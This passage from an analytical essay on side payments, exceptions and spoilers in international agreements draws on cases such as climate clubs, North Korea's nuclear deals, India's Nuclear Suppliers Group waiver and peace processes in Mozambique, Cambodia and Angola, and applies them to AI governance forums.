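Parties in the ten-party example either comply or don't, but countries in Hoel and Schneider's model choose how far to cut their emissions. A smaller group makes smaller cuts because its members consider only the damage to one another, and the cuts it pays outsiders to make are also smaller. Payments therefore reduce the emissions of countries that would have stayed outside anyway, but they can increase everyone else's by encouraging members to leave.

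In Hoel and Schneider's example with ten countries, nine join the agreement without payments and six join with them. When pollution is so damaging that the ideal cut would be 90%, total emissions are 2.62 without payments and 4.24 with them, compared with 10 if every country ignored the damage. Their formulas give emissions of 1.81 if all nine members had stayed and paid the tenth country, and 2.62, the same as without payments, if eight members had paid two outsiders. So in this case payments increase pollution if they drive away more than one of the nine members.

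The effect is larger when more countries share the problem. With 100 countries, 54 join when there are no payments but only three join when there are, and the payments achieve almost nothing.

Hoel and Schneider's membership figures seem to contain a slip. They calculate a departing country's cost of staying out as if n members remained, when only n − 1 do. Correcting this for ten countries gives eight members without payments and two with them, which makes payments look even worse. Hoel and Schneider chose the formula for this cost for simplicity, and they advise caution in drawing policy conclusions from the example.

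### Holdouts that wait and violators that return

If an offer exactly covers a holdout's cost of complying, the holdout is no better off accepting than refusing. Even a small chance of a better offer then gives it a reason to wait.

Waiting can also improve a holdout's bargaining position. In the ten-party example, a holdout's compliance is worth 10 to a group of five members and 18 to a group of nine. The holdout needs only 2 to comply in either case, but the last one left can bargain over a much larger sum. A government could counter this with an offer that shrinks over time, but only if the holdout believes the government won't improve it later.

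A party loses less by breaking a promise if it expects others to deal with it again. Suppose a government pays 4 for a promise and threatens a penalty of 6 for breaking it. If the violator expects another 4 for renewing the promise, the penalty is in effect only 2. A policy of never paying violators again would restore the full penalty, but it might also leave the dangerous conduct in place.

Regular payments can discourage a recipient from cheating, because it would lose later payments. In *Side-payments*, Sælen cites the economist Michael Finus's argument that payments give members more power over the recipient but less over one another. A donor that cheats saves both its compliance cost and its share of the payments.

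### Commitment, payment on results and the cost of staying out

Members could commit to an agreement before offering money to outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that members who do this can enlarge the agreement with payments they fund themselves, even to include every country. In the ten-party example, five committed members would each gain 14 if they paid the other five to comply, compared with 6 if they complied alone. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, also study payments from a group of committed countries to less committed ones.

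Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result follows almost trivially from assuming that members won't leave. He adds, crediting Carraro and Siniscalco, that an agreement that depends on this assumption is not self-enforcing. The objection is fair in theory, but some real commitments are hard to escape. An EU member state can't leave the AI Act without leaving the European Union, although nothing comparable keeps a government in the AI summit series.

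Another safeguard is to pay for results instead of promises. *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) comp在 three times at which members could pay a new recipient: before it does anything, after it has invested in cleaner technology, and after its emissions are known. Paying for results requires the least money whenever it works. But some recipients paid this way would invest too little and fail to cut their emissions, and paying them after they invest can work better.

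The best arrangement in the model uses a credible third party. Members give it the money in advance, and it pays the recipient only if emissions are low. This produces the widest cooperation at the lowest cost, because the recipient can't take the money and then pollute, and members can't withhold it after the recipient has kept emissions low.

Paying only for results is the most direct way to deal with a violator that sells the same promise twice, because a promise alone earns nothing. However, members have to fund the payments, so they still have a reason to leave. Someone must also be able to observe the results. When Kerr and colleagues assumed that countries could measure only total emissions, and only imperfectly, fewer agreements were self-enforcing.

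Raising the cost of staying out reduces members' incentive to leave. In the ten-party example, a group of five that pays five outsiders becomes stable if this cost rises from 2 to 4. But Hoel and Schneider warn that a regular system of payments could lower the cost by making it more acceptable to stay out. They leave this effect out of their calculations. If payments lowered the cost from 2.1 to 1.9 in the same example, even a full agreement would break up. Trade sanctions could raise the cost again, but they would also hurt the members that imposed them.

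### Simulated climate clubs

Sælen's results are much more favourable to side payments. He simulated 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, using real data on their emissions, incomes and vulnerability to climate change. Each member of a climate "club" spends 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. One or more enthusiastic founders start the club and pay other actors to join, one at a time, as long as the payers gain more from each new member than it costs them.

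How large a climate club grows depends on how much the world would gain for each dollar spent if everyone joined. If the gain is $2 and only the founders pay, China, the United States and the European Union can't start a lasting club alone or in pairs. If all three start one together, it grows to cover 85% of global emissions, with side payments of $115 billion a year. If the gain is $3, the United States alone can build a club covering 67% of emissions for $65 billion a year. Clubs usually grow larger if new members help pay for later members.

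These results depend on the large differences between countries. When Sælen made all the actors identical, the ratio had to reach 34 to 1, rather than 1.8 to 1 with the real data, before any of the clubs he considered could succeed. The countries in Hoel and Schneider's model differ only in how much they lose by staying out, so the model may be too pessimistic about problems in which a few parties matter most. Advanced AI is such a problem, because most of the computing power is in two countries.

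But Sælen also assumes away much of the problem of defection. His founders leave only if they would be better off with no club at all, so they never quit just to free-ride on the others. Every party complies with its commitments. Each recruit accepts a payment that exactly covers its net cost of joining, without holding out for more. The simulations therefore show how much payments could achieve if the parties were reliable, which Sælen assumes rather than tests.

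Even then, payments don't attract everyone. In the club started by the three largest emitters, Japan would ask for $48 billion a year to join, more than its membership is worth to the founders. Sælen concludes that rich countries are difficult to recruit with payments, and that payments on the required scale would be very hard to justify politically.

### North Korea

North Korea received payment more than once for similar promises. It joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, international inspectors suspected it of understating its plutonium production and asked to visit two more sites. North Korea announced it would withdraw from the treaty, but suspended the decision after direct talks with the United States.

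Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, centred on Yongbyon. The United States promised to arrange two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. It also promised to arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The two governments agreed to move towards normal relations.

No other member of the NPT announced its withdrawal while the Agreed Framework lasted, though members could have concluded that threatening to leave would be rewarded. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Most of them had no weapons programme to bargain with and would have lost a lot by leaving.

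Neither side kept the whole bargain. Inspectors confirmed that the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have produced much more plutonium. But it secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, although it had promised South Korea in 1992 not to have enrichment plants. Oil shipments often arrived late, and the United States did not substantially ease its sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002.

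In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

The Six-Party Talks between the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States began in August 2003. In September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. North Korea then boycotted the talks, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

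In January 2007, American and North Korean negotiators met directly in Berlin and prepared the way for a six-party agreement the following month. Under the agreement, North Korea would shut down Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of oil. It would then disable its nuclear facilities and declare all its programmes in return for aid worth another 950,000 tons of oil.

North Korea obtained a new deal for closing the same site only four months after testing a bomb, which looks like a reward for defection. But the new deal required North Korea to disable facilities that it had only frozen under the 1994 deal, and it offered less in return, with no firm promise of new reactors.

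The timing of North Korea's actions fits a reaction to undelivered promises better than a plan to be paid twice. It restarted Yongbyon after the oil stopped, and shut it down in July 2007 after recovering its money from Macau. In August 2008 it stopped disabling the site because the United States had not yet removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It resumed the work in October, after the United States did so.

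Enrichment is harder to explain that way. North Korea probably began seeking enrichment equipment in the late 1990s, when oil was still arriving. It may have been preparing for the United States to break its promises, or it may never have intended to give up the option of a bomb. Either way, it complied with the part of the 1994 deal that inspectors could check and cheated where they couldn't. Payment on results could have worked for the reactor at Yongbyon, but not for a programme that nobody outside North Korea could observe. The six parties later failed to agree on how to verify North Korea's declaration. North Korea left the talks in April 2009 and tested another nuclear device in May.

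### Concessions to rebels

Civil wars provide many more cases than nuclear diplomacy. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, studied 106 rebel groups in Africa between 1989 and 2010, of which 45 used terrorism. For each month of fighting, she recorded whether the government held formal talks with the group and what it conceded. She compared these outcomes with the number of successful terrorist attacks the group carried out in the previous month.

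Groups that carried out more attacks were more likely to get talks. The estimated chance of talks was about 30% after a month with no attacks, 50% after a month with six and 88% after a month with roughly 20. Ten attacks were associated with 1.89 times as many substantial concessions as no attacks. For political concessions alone, which exclude matters such as the venue for talks, Thomas's estimates imply a ratio of about 1.56.

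The figures for months with many attacks are uncertain because such months were rare, with an average of 0.36 attacks a month. A group that is doing well in the war may also attack more and obtain better terms, although Thomas controls for the group's strength relative to the government. Her data leave out secret talks.

Thomas argues that attacks work because they show that the government can't protect civilians, which weakens its position in the war. If she is right, a government that negotiates may be choosing the best option it has left. But the rebels still gain from the attacks, and other groups may notice.

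*Building Reputation* (Walter, 2006) looks for this wider effect in data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate one movement if their country had many ethnic groups that might make demands later. Governments that refused one challenger were also significantly less likely to face a second or third. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

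Later studies disagreed about whether concessions encourage new revolts. Bormann and Savun tried to explain the disagreement in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, using data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. They found that granting one group autonomy after a war made others more likely to rebel, while autonomy granted without a war had no detectable effect.

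Only groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in national government responded in this way. Their chance of starting a war over territory rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year after the concession, a large increase for such a rare event. The effect almost disappeared within ten years. The contrast between concessions after a war and those in peacetime is less certain, because the estimate for peacetime concessions is imprecise.

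India shows the same contrast. In the 1950s, its government granted regional autonomy to largely peaceful language movements. More groups then made demands, but they did not organise armed revolts. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her moderate rivals, and violent movements spread in the north-east. In 1989, a rebel leader from the Bodo people justified violence by pointing to the agreements other armed groups had won.

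An AI developer that stays out of a forum is very different from an armed rebel, so these figures can't predict how other developers would respond to a deal. They do suggest that paying a holdout that has broken no promise is safer than paying a violator to stop, and that it is worth watching the parties that most resemble the recipient and share its complaints.

A government can also change who benefits from a concession. In *Actually sometimes terrorism does work*, Thomas suggests that concessions to civilians or more moderate armed groups could reduce the rewards for terrorism. Some rebels would reject any settlement, but others might see that moderation brings results. A government dealing with AI companies could likewise offer market access or public contracts to every developer that passes an agreed safety test, including those that complied from the start. This would cost more than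 paying one violator, but the violator would gain no advantage over more careful competitors.

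## How exceptions and side deals can weaken a forum's rules

A direct deal can weaken a forum even if every member stays and none of them has to pay for it. When a government makes an exception for one party, others may conclude that the rule is less strict than they thought. A deal can also give a party another source of the benefits the forum offers, so the party has less reason to accept the forum's terms. Negotiating the deal may also occupy officials who would otherwise prepare the forum's next meeting.

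The United States negotiated an exception to nuclear trade rules for India between 2005 and 2008, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the rules afterwards. In 2025 it held bilateral talks with Iran while the NPT's members were preparing for their 2026 review of the treaty.

### What India received and what it accepted

India never signed the NPT, and in 1974 it exploded what it called a "peaceful" nuclear device. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting governments agree on common guidelines for nuclear trade. A few years later, the United States also stopped its nuclear exports to India. From 1992 the guidelines generally required a buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear material. India did not accept these safeguards, and it tested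 nuclear weapons again in 1998.

In July 2005, President George W. Bush promised to seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India. According to Paul Kerr's report for the US Congress, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012), this took more than three years because so many bodies had to agree. Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the two governments settled the text of their agreement in July 2007. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a nuclear inspection arrangement for India in August 2008. The NSG waived its guidelines that September, and the agreement took effect in December.

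The deal nearly failed in India. The government depended on communist and other left-wing parties for its majority, and they thought the deal would draw India into an alliance with the United States. They withdrew their support in July 2008, and the government narrowly survived a vote of confidence.

India could now buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons. It could also use a new plant, open to inspectors, to reprocess fuel supplied under the American agreement. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the waiver as "the end of India's decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

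In return, India agreed to open eight more of its power reactors to inspection by 2014, which would bring the total to 14 out of 22. It aligned its export controls with the NSG's, promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and supported negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. It kept the following outside the inspected part of its programme:

- eight power reactors and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume;
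- its enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing plants;
- several research reactors, three heavy-water plants and various military facilities.

These commitments left India a lot of discretion. It decides whether a future reactor is civilian, and Kerr points out that nothing obliged it to follow its own plan for separating civilian from military sites. It had an incentive to, however, because only inspected facilities could receive foreign help. India also signed an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access in NPT states, but its version only required it to report its nuclear exports.

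### The Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver

The NSG decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have stopped the waiver. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland asked for changes at a first meeting in August 2008. New Zealand's disarmament minister said members had proposed about 50 amendments. Several governments wanted an explicit ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an end to supplies if India tested another weapon.

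They got neither, and the final text relies on India's existing commitments and allows members to consult each other if something goes wrong. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would void the exemption, but the group could cut off supplies only by consensus, so any one government that wanted to keep selling could block a cutoff.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the deal, blamed "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments. Several governments said they had instead been persuaded by a statement on disarmament that India's foreign minister issued the day before the decision. According to Kerr, the statement contained no new commitments. It may have given reluctant governments a respectable way to accept what they could no longer resist.

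China did not block the waiver. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists China among the participants in the meeting that adopted it by consensus. Pakistan had no say in the NSG, but it was on the IAEA's board and expressed "strong reservations" about India's inspection agreement in July 2008. The board still approved the agreement by consensus.

Pakistani officials still object to the exception. Ahmed and Khan, both Pakistani diplomats, call it the "most consequential normative fracture" in the regime in *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*. One remedy they propose, admitting states to export-control groups on non-discriminatory criteria, could also benefit Pakistan. So their article shows how a rival can use one exception to argue for equal treatment, but it doesn't show how neutral governments see the deal.

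### Inspections gained and a weaker rule

The best argument for the deal is that India was not going to give up its weapons. It had built a nuclear arsenal despite three decades of export restrictions. Without the deal, eight more reactors would probably have stayed closed to inspectors, and India would have had less reason to follow the suppliers' rules when exporting nuclear technology. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni, 2006) reports that American officials also presented nuclear power as a way to limit India's carbon emissions.

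Critics can reply that inspecting more reactors doesn't necessarily limit the number of bombs. Importing fuel for the inspected reactors could free more of India's own uranium for the uninspected ones. India excluded some facilities with no strategic function from inspection because they stood on strategic sites. Reactors classed as military also continued to supply electricity to the civilian grid, so the separation between military and civilian facilities was partly nominal.

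Another objection is that the exception damaged the common rule. NPT members without nuclear weapons had given up the bomb and accepted full inspections partly in return for access to nuclear trade. India now had that access without doing either. In Verdier's terms, the founders had greatly reduced the penalty for staying out for a state that had stayed out for forty years.

The exception also made later deals easier. The first sale to India needed every NSG member's agreement, but after the waiver each government could decide almost entirely for itself. France signed a nuclear agreement with India within a month. Russia signed one in December 2008 and reportedly amended its export rules to permit sales. Kazakhstan, Canada, South Korea and several others followed by 2011.

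However, the rule survived. In 2011 the NSG agreed that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must be an NPT member in good standing, which closed one of the gaps critics had identified three years earlier. It also considered admitting India in 2011 and 2012 but did not reach a decision. The other suppliers had accepted one exception but weren't prepared to treat India as an NPT state for every purpose.

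States did not rush to leave the NPT either. WILPF counted 189 parties in 2008, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists 191. In 2010, less than two years after the waiver, the treaty's members agreed on a substantive final document, which they have not done since, as Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. In it, members urged exporters to respect the treaty's inspection requirements, so they were still defending the general rule while some of them traded with India.

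The deal may also have done slower damage by making the regime seem less fair. *Durable Institution Under Fire?* (Davis Gibbons and Herzog, 2022) identifies fairness as one of four elements that have sustained the regime, along with wide membership, adaptability and enforcement. A loss of perceived fairness would be hard to detect in membership figures, because a government can resent a treaty for years and still find it useful enough to stay.

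### Whether states follow a regime's record

The harm from an exception depends partly on how much each state cares about what others do. Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that many states comply with a treaty only if enough others do. They can't be sure how many others are complying, so they judge from the treaty's recent record.

Suppose a state will forgo nuclear weapons as long as it believes that at least 95% of the other members are doing the same. It joins believing that 98% are. Some members then turn out to have secret programmes, and the state lowers its estimate to 93%. It now has a reason to cheat, although nothing in the treaty has changed. If it cheats and other states find out, they may lower their estimates too.

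Kaplow tested the argument with yearly data on NPT members between 1968 and 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. He measured the treaty's record as the change over three years in the number of members with weapons programmes. In the model that controlled for the most background factors, an increase of one violator was associated with about 1.9 times the odds that any given member had a programme.

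This makes almost no difference for most members, because they are very unlikely to seek a bomb in any circumstances, but it matters for the few that resemble past violators. For such a state, a change from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of a weapons programme.

The association held when Kaplow controlled for weapons programmes in rival states and, in a separate check, when he counted only violations outside a state's own region. Both results count against the simpler explanation that states arm themselves because a neighbour has done so, whatever they think of the treaty. The regional check also helps with a problem in the main measure, which seems to include a state's own programme in the trend that is supposed to explain that programme.

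There are still few cases, as only nine states outside the five recognised powers pursued nuclear weapons while they were NPT members, and researchers disagree about when some of the programmes began and ended. Japan's internal debates give the argument some support, though only from a single case. Before Japan ratified the treaty, its officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek its own deterrent. A defence review in 1994–95 rejected nuclear weapons, citing among other drawbacks the harm that a breakdown of the regime would do. Kaplow (2022) develops the case in *Compliance*, a chapter of his book on the NPT.

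These findings can't settle the argument about the India deal. Kaplow mentions that many analysts regard the deal as a sign of the regime's decline, but he counts only weapons programmes in NPT member states, and India was not a member. The deal was also an exception rather than a violation, because the other suppliers approved it. It could still change what states expect to happen to those who refuse the rules, but Kaplow doesn't measure those expectations.

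He also found that NPT members with a defence pact with a nuclear power were more likely to have a weapons programme, which complicates the case for separate security guarantees. Verdier, by contrast, found that states with a superpower's guarantee joined the treaty sooner. The nuclear powers may have made pacts with the states in most danger, which would also have had the strongest reasons to want a bomb. But a guarantee may also persuade a state to sign the treaty without ensuring that it complies.

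Members can learn more from a treaty's compliance record when inspections are robust. In Kaplow's data, the record made no significant difference when few members allowed robust inspections, probably because a lack of reported violations then meant little. Members of a voluntary AI forum similarly can't tell whether others are complying or just haven't been caught. But a publicly announced exception for one developer is visible without inspections, so it could strongly influence what the other developers believe about the rules.

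### Rival venues and competing suppliers

A party doesn't have to leave a forum to benefit from an outside option. In the previous section's ten-party example, a member stays only if it would lose at least 2 points by being outside. Suppose it would lose 2.3. If a rival group offers outsiders something worth 0.5, such as cheaper chips, the loss falls to 1.8 and the member would do better to leave.

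The member could also stay and ask for easier terms. Lowering its compliance burden from 4 to 3.8 would be just enough to keep it in the forum. If the forum makes this change for everyone, the rule becomes weaker for all ten parties. If it makes the change only for that member, the others can ask for the same exception.

Competition between suppliers can also reduce the disadvantages of staying outside a forum, as it probably did when nuclear exporters stopped coordinating their controls in the late 1970s. The main purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was to stop buyers from playing suppliers against each other, and the waiver for India partly made that possible again.

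Congress made it American policy to try to prevent other suppliers from stepping in if the United States ended its nuclear trade with India. But in December 2009 Russia initialled an agreement with India under which it would keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. An American threat to stop supplies after an Indian nuclear test would therefore be less effective than if the United States were the only seller.

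The United States negotiated the exception, but other countries received the first commercial benefits. By June 2012 a French company had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium to India and Kazakhstan was supplying more. American companies, worried about an Indian law that could make suppliers liable for accidents, had not begun nuclear trade with India. France and Russia shared that concern, so competition between suppliers had not freed India from every demand, but India could obtain fuel while the argument continued.

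Smaller groups can complement a forum rather than undermine it. Dee (2024), in *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*, examines small groups of states in nuclear diplomacy between 1970 and 2020, distinguishing those that work inside multilateral institutions from those outside them. She finds that a group is more likely to complement a forum if it is willing and able to bring its work back into the forum, and if other states consider it legitimate.

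Dee also finds that the way states use small groups depends on how effective and legitimate they think the larger institution is. So although side deals may weaken a forum, governments may also make them because the forum is already failing. Counting the deals around a weak forum can't show which came first.

### Bilateral talks with Iran and the 2026 review

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2025, after the last preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, argued that American talks with Iran were putting the treaty at risk.

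One problem was that the American position conflicted with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy if they accept inspections, but the United States was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The two governments clashed over this at the preparatory meeting.

"Contradiction" may be too strong a word for this. A state can use nuclear power without enriching uranium, by buying fuel abroad, and it can agree to do less than a treaty allows. The demand that Iran give up enrichment would damage the common rule mainly if other members thought it might later apply to them, or if they compared Iran's treatment with India's. Iran was a treaty member, while India had stayed outside the treaty and kept its enrichment plants and bombs.

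The Trump administration had also not filled several senior State Department posts that normally guide American policy on the NPT. Chatham House thought the American delegation had probably relied on official statements, past positions and accounts of the bilateral talks. The delegation could attend, but it could hardly take new initiatives or lead others towards agreement. The meeting ended with little reason to expect consensus the following year, according to Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025), in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*.

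The review conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as pessimists had expected. But much had changed since the warning. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and, with Israel, began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

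The dispute with Iran did prevent agreement, but the main reported obstacles were Iran's non-compliance and the attacks on its nuclear facilities, not the demand for zero enrichment. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, pointed to a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", an obligation Iran had already accepted as an NPT member. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

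The evidence on attention is also mixed. The United States may have missed a chance to build support before the conference because of vacant posts in 2025, but its delegation was very active once the conference began. On the first day it objected to Iran's nomination as one of the vice-presidents, and it tried to delete the text's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. At the end it said it was ready to accept the final draft and proposed saving the part about improving the review process as a separate decision. Russia and China rejected that proposal.

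Other disputes alone might have caused the conference to fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause, but also mentions arguments over North Korea and the Russian-occupied nuclear power station in Ukraine. The previous two conferences also failed. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons in the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over Ukraine. It is therefore hard to say how much better the 2026 conference would have gone if the United States had given less attention to bilateral talks.

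The same Chatham House assessment recommends against using review conferences as the main place to settle active crises, because a body that needs consensus will almost certainly deadlock when members ask it to take sides. This is a reason to hold direct talks alongside a forum. The 2025 comment also suggested using bilateral meetings to clarify positions and keep them from disrupting the review. By 2026 the United States and Iran had brought their unresolved dispute into the review conference, where either could block agreement.

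Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from successive drafts. The final version included only a request that they hold "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Bilateral talks with Iran can't explain this, because the five states acted inside the forum and shared an interest in weakening their own obligations.

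## Which non-compliant parties can be bargained with

A separate deal can weaken a forum's rules or lead members to leave, so it is worth making only with a party that will respond to it. Some parties break rules because they lack the means to follow them, and paying them for another promise won't help. A few may want something that the other parties could never grant. The models of side payments leave out both cases because they assume that any party will comply if paid enough.

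### Unable or unwilling

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They thought most breaches came from unclear rules, a shortage of money, staff or technical skill, or the time it takes to change what companies and citizens do. If so, punishment is mostly wasted, and members would do better to clarify the rule, help the struggling party and keep talking to it.

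Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with regulatory agreements and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but attributed this to the kind of agreement states choose to sign. Members of a shallow treaty mostly comply without any threat of punishment. Their compliance doesn't show how they would behave under a deeper treaty, where each could gain by cheating.

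In Verdier's model, too, the more a member would gain by cheating, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. An AI summit declaration could therefore achieve excellent compliance without enforcement, but a binding limit on model development probably could not.

A single breach may not show whether a developer is unable or unwilling to comply. The Bletchley developers that were reportedly late in giving the UK's institute access to their models may have been unsure what access meant or reluctant to grant it. A government can often find out which by writing down exactly what it wants and offering to do the technical work itself. A developer that had been unable to comply should then begin to, while an unwilling one will probably find another reason to delay.

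### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

The best-known guide to parties that could comply but don't comes from research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who use violence to undermine a peace they think threatens their interests. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* credits Stedman as the first scholar to insist that some parties negotiate in bad faith, for example to buy time to regroup or to escape international pressure.

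Stedman distinguishes three types of spoiler by what they want and how firmly they want it:

- A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as security for its followers or a share of power. It may still refuse to compromise on this and make heavy sacrifices for it.
- A greedy spoiler wants more when the costs and risks are low, and settles for less when they are high.
- A total spoiler wants all the power, and no cost will change its goal.

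Stedman matches a response to each type of spoiler. Inducement, or giving the spoiler what it demands, suits a limited spoiler, provided the other parties can accept the demand. A greedy spoiler would take concessions and ask for more, so it needs what he calls socialisation, in which the outside powers overseeing the settlement set standards of acceptable conduct. They reward the spoiler for meeting the standards, punish it for breaking them, and try to persuade it of their value. Some coercion may be necessary to show it the limits.

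Coercion is the only response that suits a total spoiler, and most forms of it are risky. A total spoiler will call a bluff, and a threat to withdraw peacekeepers offers it what it wants. The remaining options are to defeat it by force or to use what Stedman calls the "departing train", in which the other parties carry out the settlement on a fixed timetable without the spoiler while outside powers protect them.

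Stedman also separates spoilers inside an agreement from those outside it. Outsiders tend to attack openly, whereas insiders comply just enough to look sincere while keeping their ability to fight. A violator in an AI forum is closer to an insider. Most AI holdouts are not spoilers, because a company that declines to sign a pledge is not usually trying to wreck it.

### RENAMO, the Khmer Rouge and UNITA

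RENAMO, a guerrilla movement that South Africa had trained and assisted, had terrorised civilians and forced children to fight. In October 1992 it signed a peace agreement with Mozambique's government. At first both sides could blame their slow compliance on the late arrival of UN peacekeepers. After the peacekeepers arrived, RENAMO boycotted the process for three months.

The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, offered recognition and money. RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, wanted people to see his movement as a legitimate national party, so the leaders of neighbouring countries began to meet him and treat him as a national politician. Italy provided $15 million to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and Ajello could release the money in return for steps towards compliance. RENAMO had little choice of funders because it controlled no diamonds, other gems or timber to sell to pay for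 more fighting.

Stedman classes RENAMO as a limited spoiler, but it kept making demands until its neighbours set a limit. Ajello granted several demands that were not in the agreement. The UN's threat to leave brought quick progress in October 1993, but it became less credible as the election approached, because the UN had spent $800 million and could hardly leave before the vote. RENAMO then tried to boycott the October 1994 election. Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept any obstruction, and the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO took part, lost and took its seats in parliament.

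The Khmer Rouge had caused nearly two million deaths during its three years in power in Cambodia. The Paris peace accords of October 1991 offered it a place on a transitional council and the chance to compete in an election if it disarmed. In June 1992 it refused to disarm unless the UN dismantled the existing government's administration, a rival party to the accords. It also interpreted the accords as requiring the removal of ethnic Vietnamese from the country.

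Yasushi Akashi, who led the UN mission, concluded that meeting the first of these demands would cause chaos and meeting the second would violate human rights. His deputy force commander wanted a show of strength, but Akashi feared that using force would divide the countries supporting the mission. He chose the "departing train" strategy, in which the election would go ahead with or without the Khmer Rouge, though it could still join. China and Thailand, its former backers, supported the timetable, and peacekeepers moved to protect the voting. The election took place in May 1993 without the major offensive that many had feared, and by 1997 a split had all but destroyed the Khmer Rouge.

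This success also left the UN dependent on the existing government to keep the election on track, so it did little when that government's police beat and killed opponents. The ruling party lost the election, responded with riots and a threat of secession, and obtained more power than its votes justified. In July 1997 it attacked its coalition partner and drove the partner's leader into exile. An AI forum that goes ahead without one major developer could also become too dependent on the remaining ones to hold them to the rules.

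UNITA, Jonas Savimbi's rebel movement in Angola, signed an agreement with the government in May 1991. The agreement offered UNITA a place in a joint army and a chance to win an election, but nothing if it lost the vote. Both sides had rejected power-sharing because each expected to win. In the first round of the September 1992 presidential election, Savimbi received about 40% of the vote and the president 49.5%. Savimbi alleged fraud, although international observers found none, and his army went back to war.

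The United States pressed the Angolan government to share power with Jonas Savimbi, the leader of UNITA. American diplomats in Angola thought Savimbi was after complete control and wanted an ultimatum backed by force, but officials in Washington thought he only wanted a better deal. He kept fighting, and UNITA did not return to negotiations until November 1993, after the government's army had won back territory, the United States had recognised the government and the UN had imposed sanctions. By then about 300,000 Angolans had died.

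### Character or opportunity

Stedman thinks the leaders' personalities explain much of the difference between Mozambique and Angola. In 2007 Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major objected that a party's behaviour depends less on its type than on its power and opportunities. A party will undermine an agreement when it is strong enough to gain by doing so, whoever leads it. Outside powers should therefore spend less effort diagnosing a party's character and more on changing what it stands to gain or lose.

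Stedman's own account contains much of the evidence for this. In 1992 Savimbi had a disciplined army, income from diamond mines and an opponent whose soldiers were deserting. His generals told him a surprise attack could take the country. Dhlakama had a few thousand troops in reserve and no independent income. A cautious leader in Savimbi's position might also have gone back to war, and an ambitious one in Dhlakama's might have accepted defeat.

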